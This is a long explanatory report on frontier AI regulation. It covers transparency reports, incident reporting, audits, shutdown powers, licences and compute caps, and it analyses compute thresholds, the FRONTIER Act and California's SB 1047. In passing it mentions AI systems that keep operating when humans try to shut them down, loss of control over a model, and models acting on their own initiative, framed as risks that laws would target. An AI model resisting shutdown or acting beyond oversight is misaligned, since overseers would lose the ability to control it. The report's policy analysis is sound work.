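# Steps in Frontier AI Regulation: From Transparency Reports to Training Licences and Compute Caps

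## What the steps are

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws and proposals that deal with the most powerful general-purpose AI models and the few companies able to build them. These measures form six steps, ranked by how much decision-making power they take from the developer: transparency reporting (such as a duty to publish a safety plan), incident reporting, independent audits, powers to stop a model, training licences and compute caps (a ban on training above a certain size). By December 2026 some US states had written the first three into law, bills in Congress contained the fourth, and training licences and compute caps were still proposals.

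### Training, weights and FLOP

An AI model these laws cover consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the model text or other data, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. A long first stage, called pretraining, produces a general model, and shorter stages such as fine-tuning then shape its behaviour. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main federal bill of the year, similarly defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how an input becomes an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without the company that trained it, so the bill includes theft of the weights among the incidents a developer must report.

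A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, for instance one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of them that went into a model, and the usual line in US texts is 10^26. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the peak speed of a leading AI chip of 2023, would need some 3,200 years to get there; ten thousand such chips, running perfectly, would need about 116 days. (FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of the hardware and not the size of the job.)

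The figure of 10^26 is a compute threshold. Training above it is allowed but brings legal duties. A compute cap prohibits all training above a set amount of compute.

### The six steps

1. Transparency reporting. The developer publishes a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks, usually called a frontier AI framework, and keeps to it. With each new model it also publishes a report on the model's uses, limits and risk assessments, no later than the day of release.
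2. Incident reporting. When something goes dangerously wrong, such as a theft of weights or a loss of control over a model, the developer tells a government office within a fixed time. The FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours.
3. Independent audit. At regular intervals the developer opens its records, staff and systems to an outside body, which checks whether the developer follows its own plan (a compliance audit) or whether the plan is good enough (an adequacy assessment).
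4. Powers to stop a model. The developer must suspend or restrict a particular model when the government or a court orders it to, typically because of imminent danger.
5. Training licences. Before it starts to train a large model, the developer applies to the government and waits for permission.
6. Compute caps. The developer keeps every training run below a fixed amount or rate of computing, however good its safety evidence may be.

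Some proposals fall between these. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their strongest models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If the government must also consent to the release, the requirement is called deployment approval. It is stricter than a power to stop a model in an emergency but looser than a training licence, because the model already exists when the government reviews it.

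Registration differs from licensing because a licensing authority can refuse an applicant. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer that develops or operates a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee faces a penalty of $10,000 a day. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the registration clause gives the official who receives it no power to refuse.

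### Where the order comes from

Much of the general scheme goes back to July 2023, when Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly in frontier models, that it is hard to prevent misuse of a model once it is deployed, and that it is hard to stop its capabilities from spreading. They proposed three building blocks: expert processes to set safety standards for developers, registration and reporting to show regulators what companies were building, and a mechanism to make companies comply with the standards. They considered self-regulation an important first step towards compliance, but not a sufficient one. The stronger options they considered were supervisory authorities with enforcement powers and, beyond those, licences for frontier models, but the scheme did not include a cap on compute.

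The full six-step sequence is reconstructed from many separate proposals. State legislatures have so far moved through the steps in roughly this order. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits to the kind of transparency law that California and New York already had. The federal draft of June 2026 then expanded the audits.

The requirements can be ordered by what they depend on as well as by severity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the apparent list of obligations in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework is "a sequence with unstated prerequisites", because the evaluations, comparable reports and audits in it rely on methods that do not yet exist. This order can differ from the order of severity, since a mild requirement may depend on a method that nobody has, while a severe one may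 need little more than a signature.

A single proposal can also combine several steps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill that combines safety plans, incident reports, outside evaluators and a narrow power to stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only a federal judge could use that power, at the Commerce Department's request. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that goes further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), it includes compulsory risk assessments before training and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor. An assessment before training would amount to a licence only if the government had to approve the result.

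### What binds and what does not

Statutes are legally binding, unlike much of what is called AI regulation. A legislature passes them, usually with the signature of the president or governor, and courts enforce them. A statute can be enacted months or years before it comes into force. It may also leave the details to regulations that an agency writes later. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety plans, and would give large developers at least a year to publish their plans.

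A bill is a text that a legislator has introduced, and it has no legal force. The FRONTIER Act began in June 2026 as a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July they introduced its successor, H.R. 9925, which went to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By November, Politico reported, Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte (summarised in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). She released a summary of the new version on 19 November, but the full text was still unavailable ten days later (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

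Any pending federal bill that isn't enacted before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that House Republicans hope to pass the summer's AI bill before then. However, the text the Russian newspaper describes, which includes $100 million a year for a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, resembles the June draft more than the July bill.

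Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, too few to legislate alone. The podcast host Rob Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overcoming a filibuster takes 60 senators, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives.

State bills can fail too. Utah's HB 286 would have required safety plans and incident reports. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

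An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It cannot create new duties for private companies unless a statute gives the president that power, and the next president can revoke it. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order left the state laws in place. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that a president has no authority to eliminate them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). A 2026 order set up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models.

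The weakest step is a voluntary accord, in which companies promise to do something and face no penalty under the accord if they stop. Seven AI companies gave the White House this kind of promise on safety testing in July 2023.

### How far each step has got

| Step | The developer's duty | What government must be able to do | Status in the United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency reporting | Publish a safety plan, and a report with each new model | Set the required contents and catch false statements | In force in California (SB 53); enacted in New York (RAISE Act), in force from 1 January 2027; federal bill |
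| Incident reporting | Report dangerous events within hours or days | Receive reports in confidence, understand them and react | In force in California (SB 53); enacted in New York (RAISE Act), in force from 1 January 2027; federal bills |
| Independent audit | Give outside examiners access to records, staff and systems | Make sure that auditors are competent and independent, and act on what they find | Enacted in Illinois (SB 315); federal bill |
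| Powers to stop a model | Halt or restrict a model on order | Recognise imminent danger, act quickly and check that the model is off | Federal bills |
| Training licences | Get permission before a large training run | Know of runs in advance, judge a model that does not exist yet, find unlicensed runs | Proposal only |
| Compute caps | Keep every run under a fixed amount or rate of computing | Measure computing in data centres, including those abroad | Proposal only |

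Congress could override the state entries through preemption, in which federal law removes the states' power to legislate on the same matter. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the steps that states have taken. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws that the bill would displace. Trahan's rewrite would make the federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws stand.

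Two bills from 23 July would let the federal government stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would give this power to the Secretary of Commerce. The AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the Department of Homeland Security and require companies to keep the technical means of shutting down their systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). California may follow. Recommendations the state published on 18 November, which are not law, call for baseline safety standards, and Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* lists the recommendations among the proposals for emergency shutdowns.

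Licensing has drawn political interest, but no bill would license individual training runs. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed licences for training, while Representative Pramila Jayapal wants to license AI companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her framework. Any AI company valued at $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority, and every charter would come up for reapproval after ten years. Jayapal has not introduced the framework as a bill.

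Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. This puts it near the top of the sequence in severity. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, such as continuing to operate when a human tries to shut it down. A compute cap instead limits the amount of computing used to create a system, which somebody can measure before the system exists.

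The legislation is thinnest on the third column of the table. The FRONTIER Act assigns nearly all its work to the new Under Secretary, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong essay, criticizes how little the Act does to set up the office that would carry it out. A reporting duty can be in force for years while the government lacks the staff to read the reports.

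### Steps and tiers

A step is a kind of requirement, whereas a tier is a class of developer within one law. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

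Duties increase with a developer's size. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety plan, register, and pay for a yearly compliance audit. Very large developers must do all of this and retain a licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Representative Scott Franklin defended the arrangement by arguing that not every AI developer needs the same regulation.

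The tiers therefore do not match the steps one to one. For example, a start-up might have $20 million in revenue, have spent $300 million on AI development and have trained one model above the line. It would have to publish a transparency report and send incident reports to the government, but it would not need an auditor. The Secretary of Commerce could still suspend its model, because the bill's emergency power covers frontier developers of every size. If the start-up grew into a higher tier after the law had taken full effect, it would have 90 days to meet the heavier duties.

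## Deciding who is covered: compute, revenue and spending

Before any of the six steps can apply, legislators have to define which models and companies it covers. People disagree about how to measure danger, so legislators have instead used quantities they can count: the number of operations used to train a model, and the money its developer earns or spends.

### Counting operations

Developers cut training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token the computer runs the model forwards to produce a prediction, which takes about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition). It then works backwards to find how each weight should change, which takes about four more. Hence the usual estimate:

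training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are its weights. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, and for those models the formula includes only these active parameters.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^11 (300 billion) active parameters on 5 × 10^13 (50 trillion) tokens. The run takes 6 × 3 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, a tenth below the US threshold. The developer then adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. If this stage takes another 2 × 10^25 operations, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

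The model is over the threshold because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count later training. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, adds together the compute used in the original run and in any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a detailed defence of such thresholds, would count only pretraining, which would leave this model out. Heim and Koessler argued that the known statistical laws relate performance to pretraining compute, and that companies fine-tune the same model many times, so counting each round would be a nuisance. They also thought that leaving out fine-tuning would make little difference, because it usually took around 1% of pretraining compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew, apart from one small robotics model.

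That last reason has since become weaker. A year later, the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan reported in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that industry observers put all training after pretraining at 10 to 20% of the total, and that many expected the share to grow. In the example it is 18%, which is enough to determine coverage.

An outsider can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their speed and the time they ran. This method requires no knowledge of the model's design.

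Neither method determines which computing to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to count a run that crashed and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, or an experimental technique that brought no improvement. They also ask whether a model that keeps learning after release is still in training. A recital of the EU's AI Act includes the computing used to produce synthetic data (training text written by another model), whereas the FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention it.

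The bill is also unclear about models that one company trains and another fine-tunes. A small company might download a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tune it for a few days. If the original run counts towards the small company's total, the company becomes a frontier developer. Heim and Koessler thought that the exact method of counting hardly mattered while training compute was growing fourfold a year. That is true for a developer going from 10^25 to 10^27 operations, but it doesn't help one planning a run of 9 × 10^25.

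### Where the lines are

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set the first US compute threshold at 10^26 training operations. Developers of models above it had to tell the government about planned and current training, report how they protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order also set a hardware threshold, requiring cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second with network links above 100 gigabits a second (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

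The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The model in the example would cross this threshold well before pretraining ends.

California's SB 53 combines a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations with a test of company size. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face stricter requirements, but smaller developers of frontier models must still publish a transparency report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The FRONTIER Act's tiers depend on both revenue and spending.

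| Instrument | Compute line | Company test | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | In force |
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 | Large: over $500 million revenue in a year | In force |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | 10^26 | Large: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Pending in the House; Trahan is rewriting it |

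The two company tests cover different firms. A laboratory with a model above the line, $3 billion of AI spending and $400 million of revenue a year would be large under the federal bill but not in California. A software company with $600 million of annual revenue, one model above the line and $200 million of AI spending in three years would be large in California only. A laboratory that has spent $5 billion and sells nothing yet would be large under neither test, since the federal bill requires both revenue and spending. This looks like a flaw, because a company can build a very capable model before it has any customers.

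### The case for a compute line

Heim and Koessler give three main reasons for basing a threshold on training compute. Developers can calculate it before training starts. It is hard to reduce without making the model worse, and outsiders such as cloud companies can verify it. It also correlates with capability, and therefore with risk. They add that compute tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small companies. They estimate that the chips for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, compared with $7 million for 10^25.

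They conclude that compute should serve as an initial filter to identify which models regulators should examine, and that tests of each model should then determine which safeguards it needs. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which subjects online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to closer assessment without assuming that each is harmful. They concede that compute is only a rough predictor of a model's training error, as training error is of capability and capability is of risk. Evidence that compute is a crude measure of danger therefore doesn't by itself refute their proposal. The filter fails if it misses many dangerous models or catches more harmless ones than regulators can handle.

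Developers can forecast the compute for a large run fairly well before it starts. Such runs cost millions, so companies plan them in detail, and the formula needs only the size of the model and the amount of data. Training after pretraining makes the forecast less certain. The developer in the example may decide on the reinforcement-learning stage only after seeing how pretraining went, and until then it has no frontier model. Any duty that should apply while the weights are being made, such as protecting them from theft, would therefore start late.

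### Staying under the line

A legal threshold could give developers a reason to stay below it. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, compared compute thresholds with the rule that US banks must report transactions above $10,000. That rule led many customers to split large payments into smaller ones. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is harder to game than a benchmark score because, for a given design and training method, using less compute produces a weaker model.

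The reply depends on the words "given design and method". In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". The student can be nearly as capable with far less compute, since it doesn't have to learn everything from raw text. The FRONTIER Act's definition doesn't add the teacher's compute to the student's. A company that makes both is still a frontier developer because of the teacher, but it doesn't have to publish a transparency report for the student. An outside company that distils the teacher may not be covered at all.

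European law partly addresses this problem. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the AI Act also allows regulators to classify a model using technical tools, indicators and benchmarks, so a strong student model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP may still be covered. The US definition has no such alternative.

Outsiders could in principle check how much compute a developer uses, but today they mostly take the developer's word for it. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on figures that companies report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to verify them. Cloud companies record chips and hours for billing, but those records don't cover a developer's own data centres, and no single provider has records of a whole run that is spread over several. The premise that compute is hard to hide therefore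 depends on checks that governments could build but haven't.

### Does more compute mean more capability?

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) challenges the link between compute and capability. She shows that small models increasingly beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. She attributes this to better data and training methods, and concludes that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She adds that no government had justified choosing 10^26 or 10^25 over any other number, and that no model deployed when she wrote met the American threshold.

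Her examples compare model sizes, which is not quite the same as comparing compute. By the formula above, a model with a tenth of the parameters and ten times the training text takes just as many operations. Her examples also compare newer models with older ones, whereas Heim and Koessler's claim is about models built with the same methods. The undated article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published by Transformer, adds that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. Both claims can be true even if a small new model outperforms a much larger old one.

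Better evidence comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 benchmarks. Within a family of models built to the same recipe, they modelled capability as

C = k log F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the return on extra compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. The distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the same scale is 1.05 units. More compute does buy capability, then, but b has been rising as well, by about 0.3 units a year among the leading models.

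Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that some dangerous systems need hardly any compute. For example, Ukrainian forces use models with only millions of parameters on modest hardware, and one Chinese dataset is used to train software to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. No change to the 10^26 threshold would catch these systems. Heim and Koessler would leave them to other laws, and the FRONTIER Act covers only general-purpose models. The objection is stronger against a government that treats its compute threshold as its whole policy on AI and security.

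### How the line drifts

A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse guide to capability as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of g each year, a result that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / g^t after t years. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of g is about 6. A second measure, based on the models with the best algorithms rather than the highest capability, gives about 9.

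| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed two years later for a 10^26 result |
|---|---|
| 1× (low end of the range) | 10^26 |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6× (central estimate) | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 9× (second measure) | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 50× (high end of the range) | 4 × 10^22 |

Even a threefold annual gain in efficiency brings the compute required close to the European threshold within two years, and a sixfold gain brings it far below both thresholds. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a $70 million run would cost roughly $8 million after two years at the slower rate and $2 million at the faster, even if chip prices did not fall.

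These estimates are very uncertain. They depend on k, which Ho and colleagues could measure in only three model families. The first two Llama generations imply gains of four- to fivefold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They also assumed, without the data to test it, that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale. Heim and Koessler mention "effective compute", a figure corrected for better algorithms, as a proxy that tracks risk more closely but is harder to measure. Because estimates run from no gain to fiftyfold, a legislature would find it hard to choose which correction to put into law.

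Meanwhile, more models exceed the compute threshold as companies buy more chips and each chip does more computation per dollar. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 81 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 165 would exceed 10^25. Many of them will be well behind the best models of the time. A fixed threshold can therefore miss some dangerous models while covering ordinary ones.

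Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what "frontier" means, and Toner and Fist separate two meanings. If it means the most advanced models anyone has built, whose abilities nobody has yet seen, the threshold must rise to keep up with them. If it means any model above a certain level of risk, the threshold should fall as smaller training runs reach that level, unless experience shows the level to be harmless or society learns to defend itself.

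The FRONTIER Act mixes the two. It requires the new Under Secretary of Commerce to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking account of advances in algorithms. But the Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds. The official must review them at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted. Any increase takes effect at least 180 days after the final rule. If a training run of 10^25 operations produced a model able to help someone build a biological weapon, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it, and Congress would have to amend the law.

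The restriction does protect small companies from an official who keeps extending the rules. It would be easier to defend if the bill had another way to cover a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, as EU law does.

Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically, covering a fixed percentile of each year's models as ranked by an index of several measures instead of compute alone. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable, and officials would not have to guess the scale of future models. But it follows the first meaning of "frontier", so a model that was among the strongest in one year could fall outside the rules three years later while remaining just as dangerous. It would also lose the advance notice that makes compute thresholds attractive, because developers would find it hard to know before training whether their model would rank in the top group.

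### Computing spent after training

A trained model also uses compute whenever it answers, which is called inference. Letting a model write out a long chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt, often improves the result. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was built to work this way. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although it had almost certainly taken less than 10^26 operations to train.

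Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below the threshold might match one above it if given enough inference compute. Ord adds that a model of GPT-4's level, given 100,000 times its usual inference compute, might be unable to use most of it, and that getting past such plateaus takes considerable research.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that none of the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and the UK's voluntary code sets a duty that depends on inference. He suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 with heavy inference, but this is not a measured result.

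Adding inference compute to the total would not fix the threshold. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so the model in the example uses 6 × 10^11 operations per token. A thousand attempts at a hard problem, at 100,000 tokens each, would use 6 × 10^19 operations. This is less than a millionth of the training compute, yet it may be enough to make the difference between failing and solving the problem. Meanwhile, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, at 9 × 10^25 operations, would cross 10^26 after about 17 days of public use at a trillion tokens a day, without becoming more capable. As Ord says, a threshold that included inference would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. He considers keeping 10^26 for pretraining and adding a smaller threshold for some other systems.

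Most of these later writers would still use compute as a first screen. Ansari calls training thresholds necessary but insufficient, and his survey of the debate finds a similar view among other authors, who also want capability tests and monitoring after release. Heim and Koessler started from a similar position. The remaining dispute is over how often the screen will miss a model that poses serious risks.

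### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to stop defining models at all. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties would then apply to the whole company. (Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy.)

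They argue that much of the danger lies outside any single model. If a company fails to guard a new training method, a foreign government may steal it and build its own model. An employee may sabotage the systems that monitor safety. Dozens of small models working together may be as dangerous as one large model. They compare AI with finance, where American law often regulates the bank rather than each product, because a failure in the bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs rarely change in this way after they leave the factory, so the law can assess them product by product.

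Regulating the company also avoids having to decide when a model counts as new. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and extend existing models, so a law that requires a report for each new model has to define which changes count. The FRONTIER Act leaves that to regulations on "substantial modification". Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities they have found, and between those reports whenever they make a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk. They also expect a spending test to need fewer updates, since the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models.

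A company could try to divide its spending among subsidiaries to avoid being covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know this trick from banking and bankruptcy law, and that it would be conspicuous in an industry with so few leading firms. How a law defines affiliates still matters. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), treats firms as affiliates if they are under common control "directly or indirectly". The FRONTIER Act's definition includes only control through an intermediary. Read literally, it excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly, though a court might read it differently.

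SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act combine compute and financial tests, but the financial tests apply only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold. A company that spent $10 billion on many smaller models and a great deal of inference, keeping each model under the threshold, would have no obligations under these provisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it.

Their test has the opposite weakness of overlooking dangerous models at small companies. If methods keep improving at roughly the rates above, a firm with a few million dollars could soon repeat a training run that once cost $70 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, but they think the leading companies would still need special rules because new kinds of risk would appear there first. They also recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure against misuse. They say they have no very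 good answer for how to regulate the many developers behind the frontier.

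## SB 1047: most of the steps in one bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco that contained most of the six steps. It combined published safety plans, incident reports and yearly audits with a ban on releasing models that posed too great a risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The final version sent to him, known as the enrolled text, is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

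### Which models and which harms

The bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and used more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, also took on a developer's duties. The bill had no revenue test and no tiers.

The dollar test would have mattered more each year. If computing prices halved, a training run that had cost $150 million would cost $75 million and fall outside the law. The state's Government Operations Agency was to update the compute thresholds by January 2027 and every year after that. It could lower them as well as raise them, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow. But it could not change the dollar amounts, which followed inflation, so a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train would have stayed outside the law even if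 the agency lowered the compute thresholds.

The duties concerned "critical harm". This covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be a crime if a person did them, and other similarly serious harms. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

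### The provisions by step

| Provision | Step | Deadline | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol | Transparency reporting | Before training starts; changes published within 30 days | Developer scale |
| Statement of compliance | Transparency reporting | Within 30 days after first release or use, then yearly | Developer scale |
| Incident report | Incident reporting | 72 hours | Developer scale |
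| Outside audit | Independent audit | Yearly from 1 January 2026 | Developer scale; auditors pay on the operator scale |
| Ability to shut the model down | Powers to stop a model | Before training starts | Developer scale |
| Ban on release or use at unreasonable risk | Powers to stop a model | From first release or use outside testing | Developer scale |
| Customer checks at computing clusters | None of the six, but licences and caps would need them | Each time a customer uses enough computing to train a covered model | Operator scale |

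The developer scale capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the price of the computing used to train the model, and for later ones at 30%. For a $100 million training run, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The operator scale had no such condition. Its maximum penalties were $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, up to $10 million in total for related violations.

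The protocol was the developer's written plan for managing the risk of critical harm. It had to describe how the developer would test the model and when the developer would shut it down, in terms objective enough for an outsider to check whether the plan had been followed. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the full version to the state Attorney General on request.

Reportable incidents included near misses in which nobody was hurt. A developer had to report the theft of weights, a serious failure of its controls, or a model acting on its own initiative if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

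The audit is harder to classify. Auditors would have checked compliance with the bill's main section, which included a duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. They would therefore have had to form some view of whether a company's safeguards were good enough, which goes further than checking whether the company followed its own plan.

The shutdown provision required the developer to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant ending the training and operation of the model and of every copy the developer controlled. It gave no official direct control over a shutdown. The developer decided when to carry one out, subject to its own protocol and any court order.

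The bill required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough computing to train a covered model, ask what the computing was for, and be able to cut them off. It used the same hardware threshold as President Biden's 2023 executive order. A cluster at that threshold, running at full capacity, would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days. Operators had to keep the records for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request, but they did not have to alert anyone to a large run, so the state could have investigated a run afterwards but might not have known about it in advance.

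### What the August amendments took out

Earlier versions were stricter. On 15 August 2024 Wiener accepted a long list of changes, some of which came from Anthropic, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, set out the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

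The largest change removed the Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator that would have received the developers' plans and certifications. The Government Operations Agency took over its main tasks, which were updating the compute thresholds, writing rules for auditors and issuing safety guidance. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models remained to approve the agency's rules and guidance.

The amendments also stopped the Attorney General from seeking civil penalties for most violations that had hurt nobody. Under the amended bill, a developer that never wrote a protocol would face no fine unless the failure led to harm or an imminent threat. The Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or to stop. But as Calvin notes, California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

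The amended bill also no longer required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and it replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care". Reasonable care depends on a developer's conduct rather than the result, so a company that took sensible precautions and still caused a disaster would have had a better defence.

The same amendments added a publication requirement. Under the earlier version, developers would have sent their full protocols and audit reports to the Frontier Model Division. With the division removed, the bill required them to publish redacted versions instead, so the public could do some of the reviewing that the regulator would have done.

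### A complete plan and an unsafe model

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing to train a model. It publishes a complete protocol, follows it exactly, and releases the model. The Attorney General's advisers then conclude that the model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon.

SB 1047 never required a developer to get the state's permission, which the state could have refused under a licensing law. The developer had to finish its protocol before training and its risk assessment before release, but it could send its first statement of compliance up to 30 days after release. The public might therefore have been using the model for a month before the state received the assessment.

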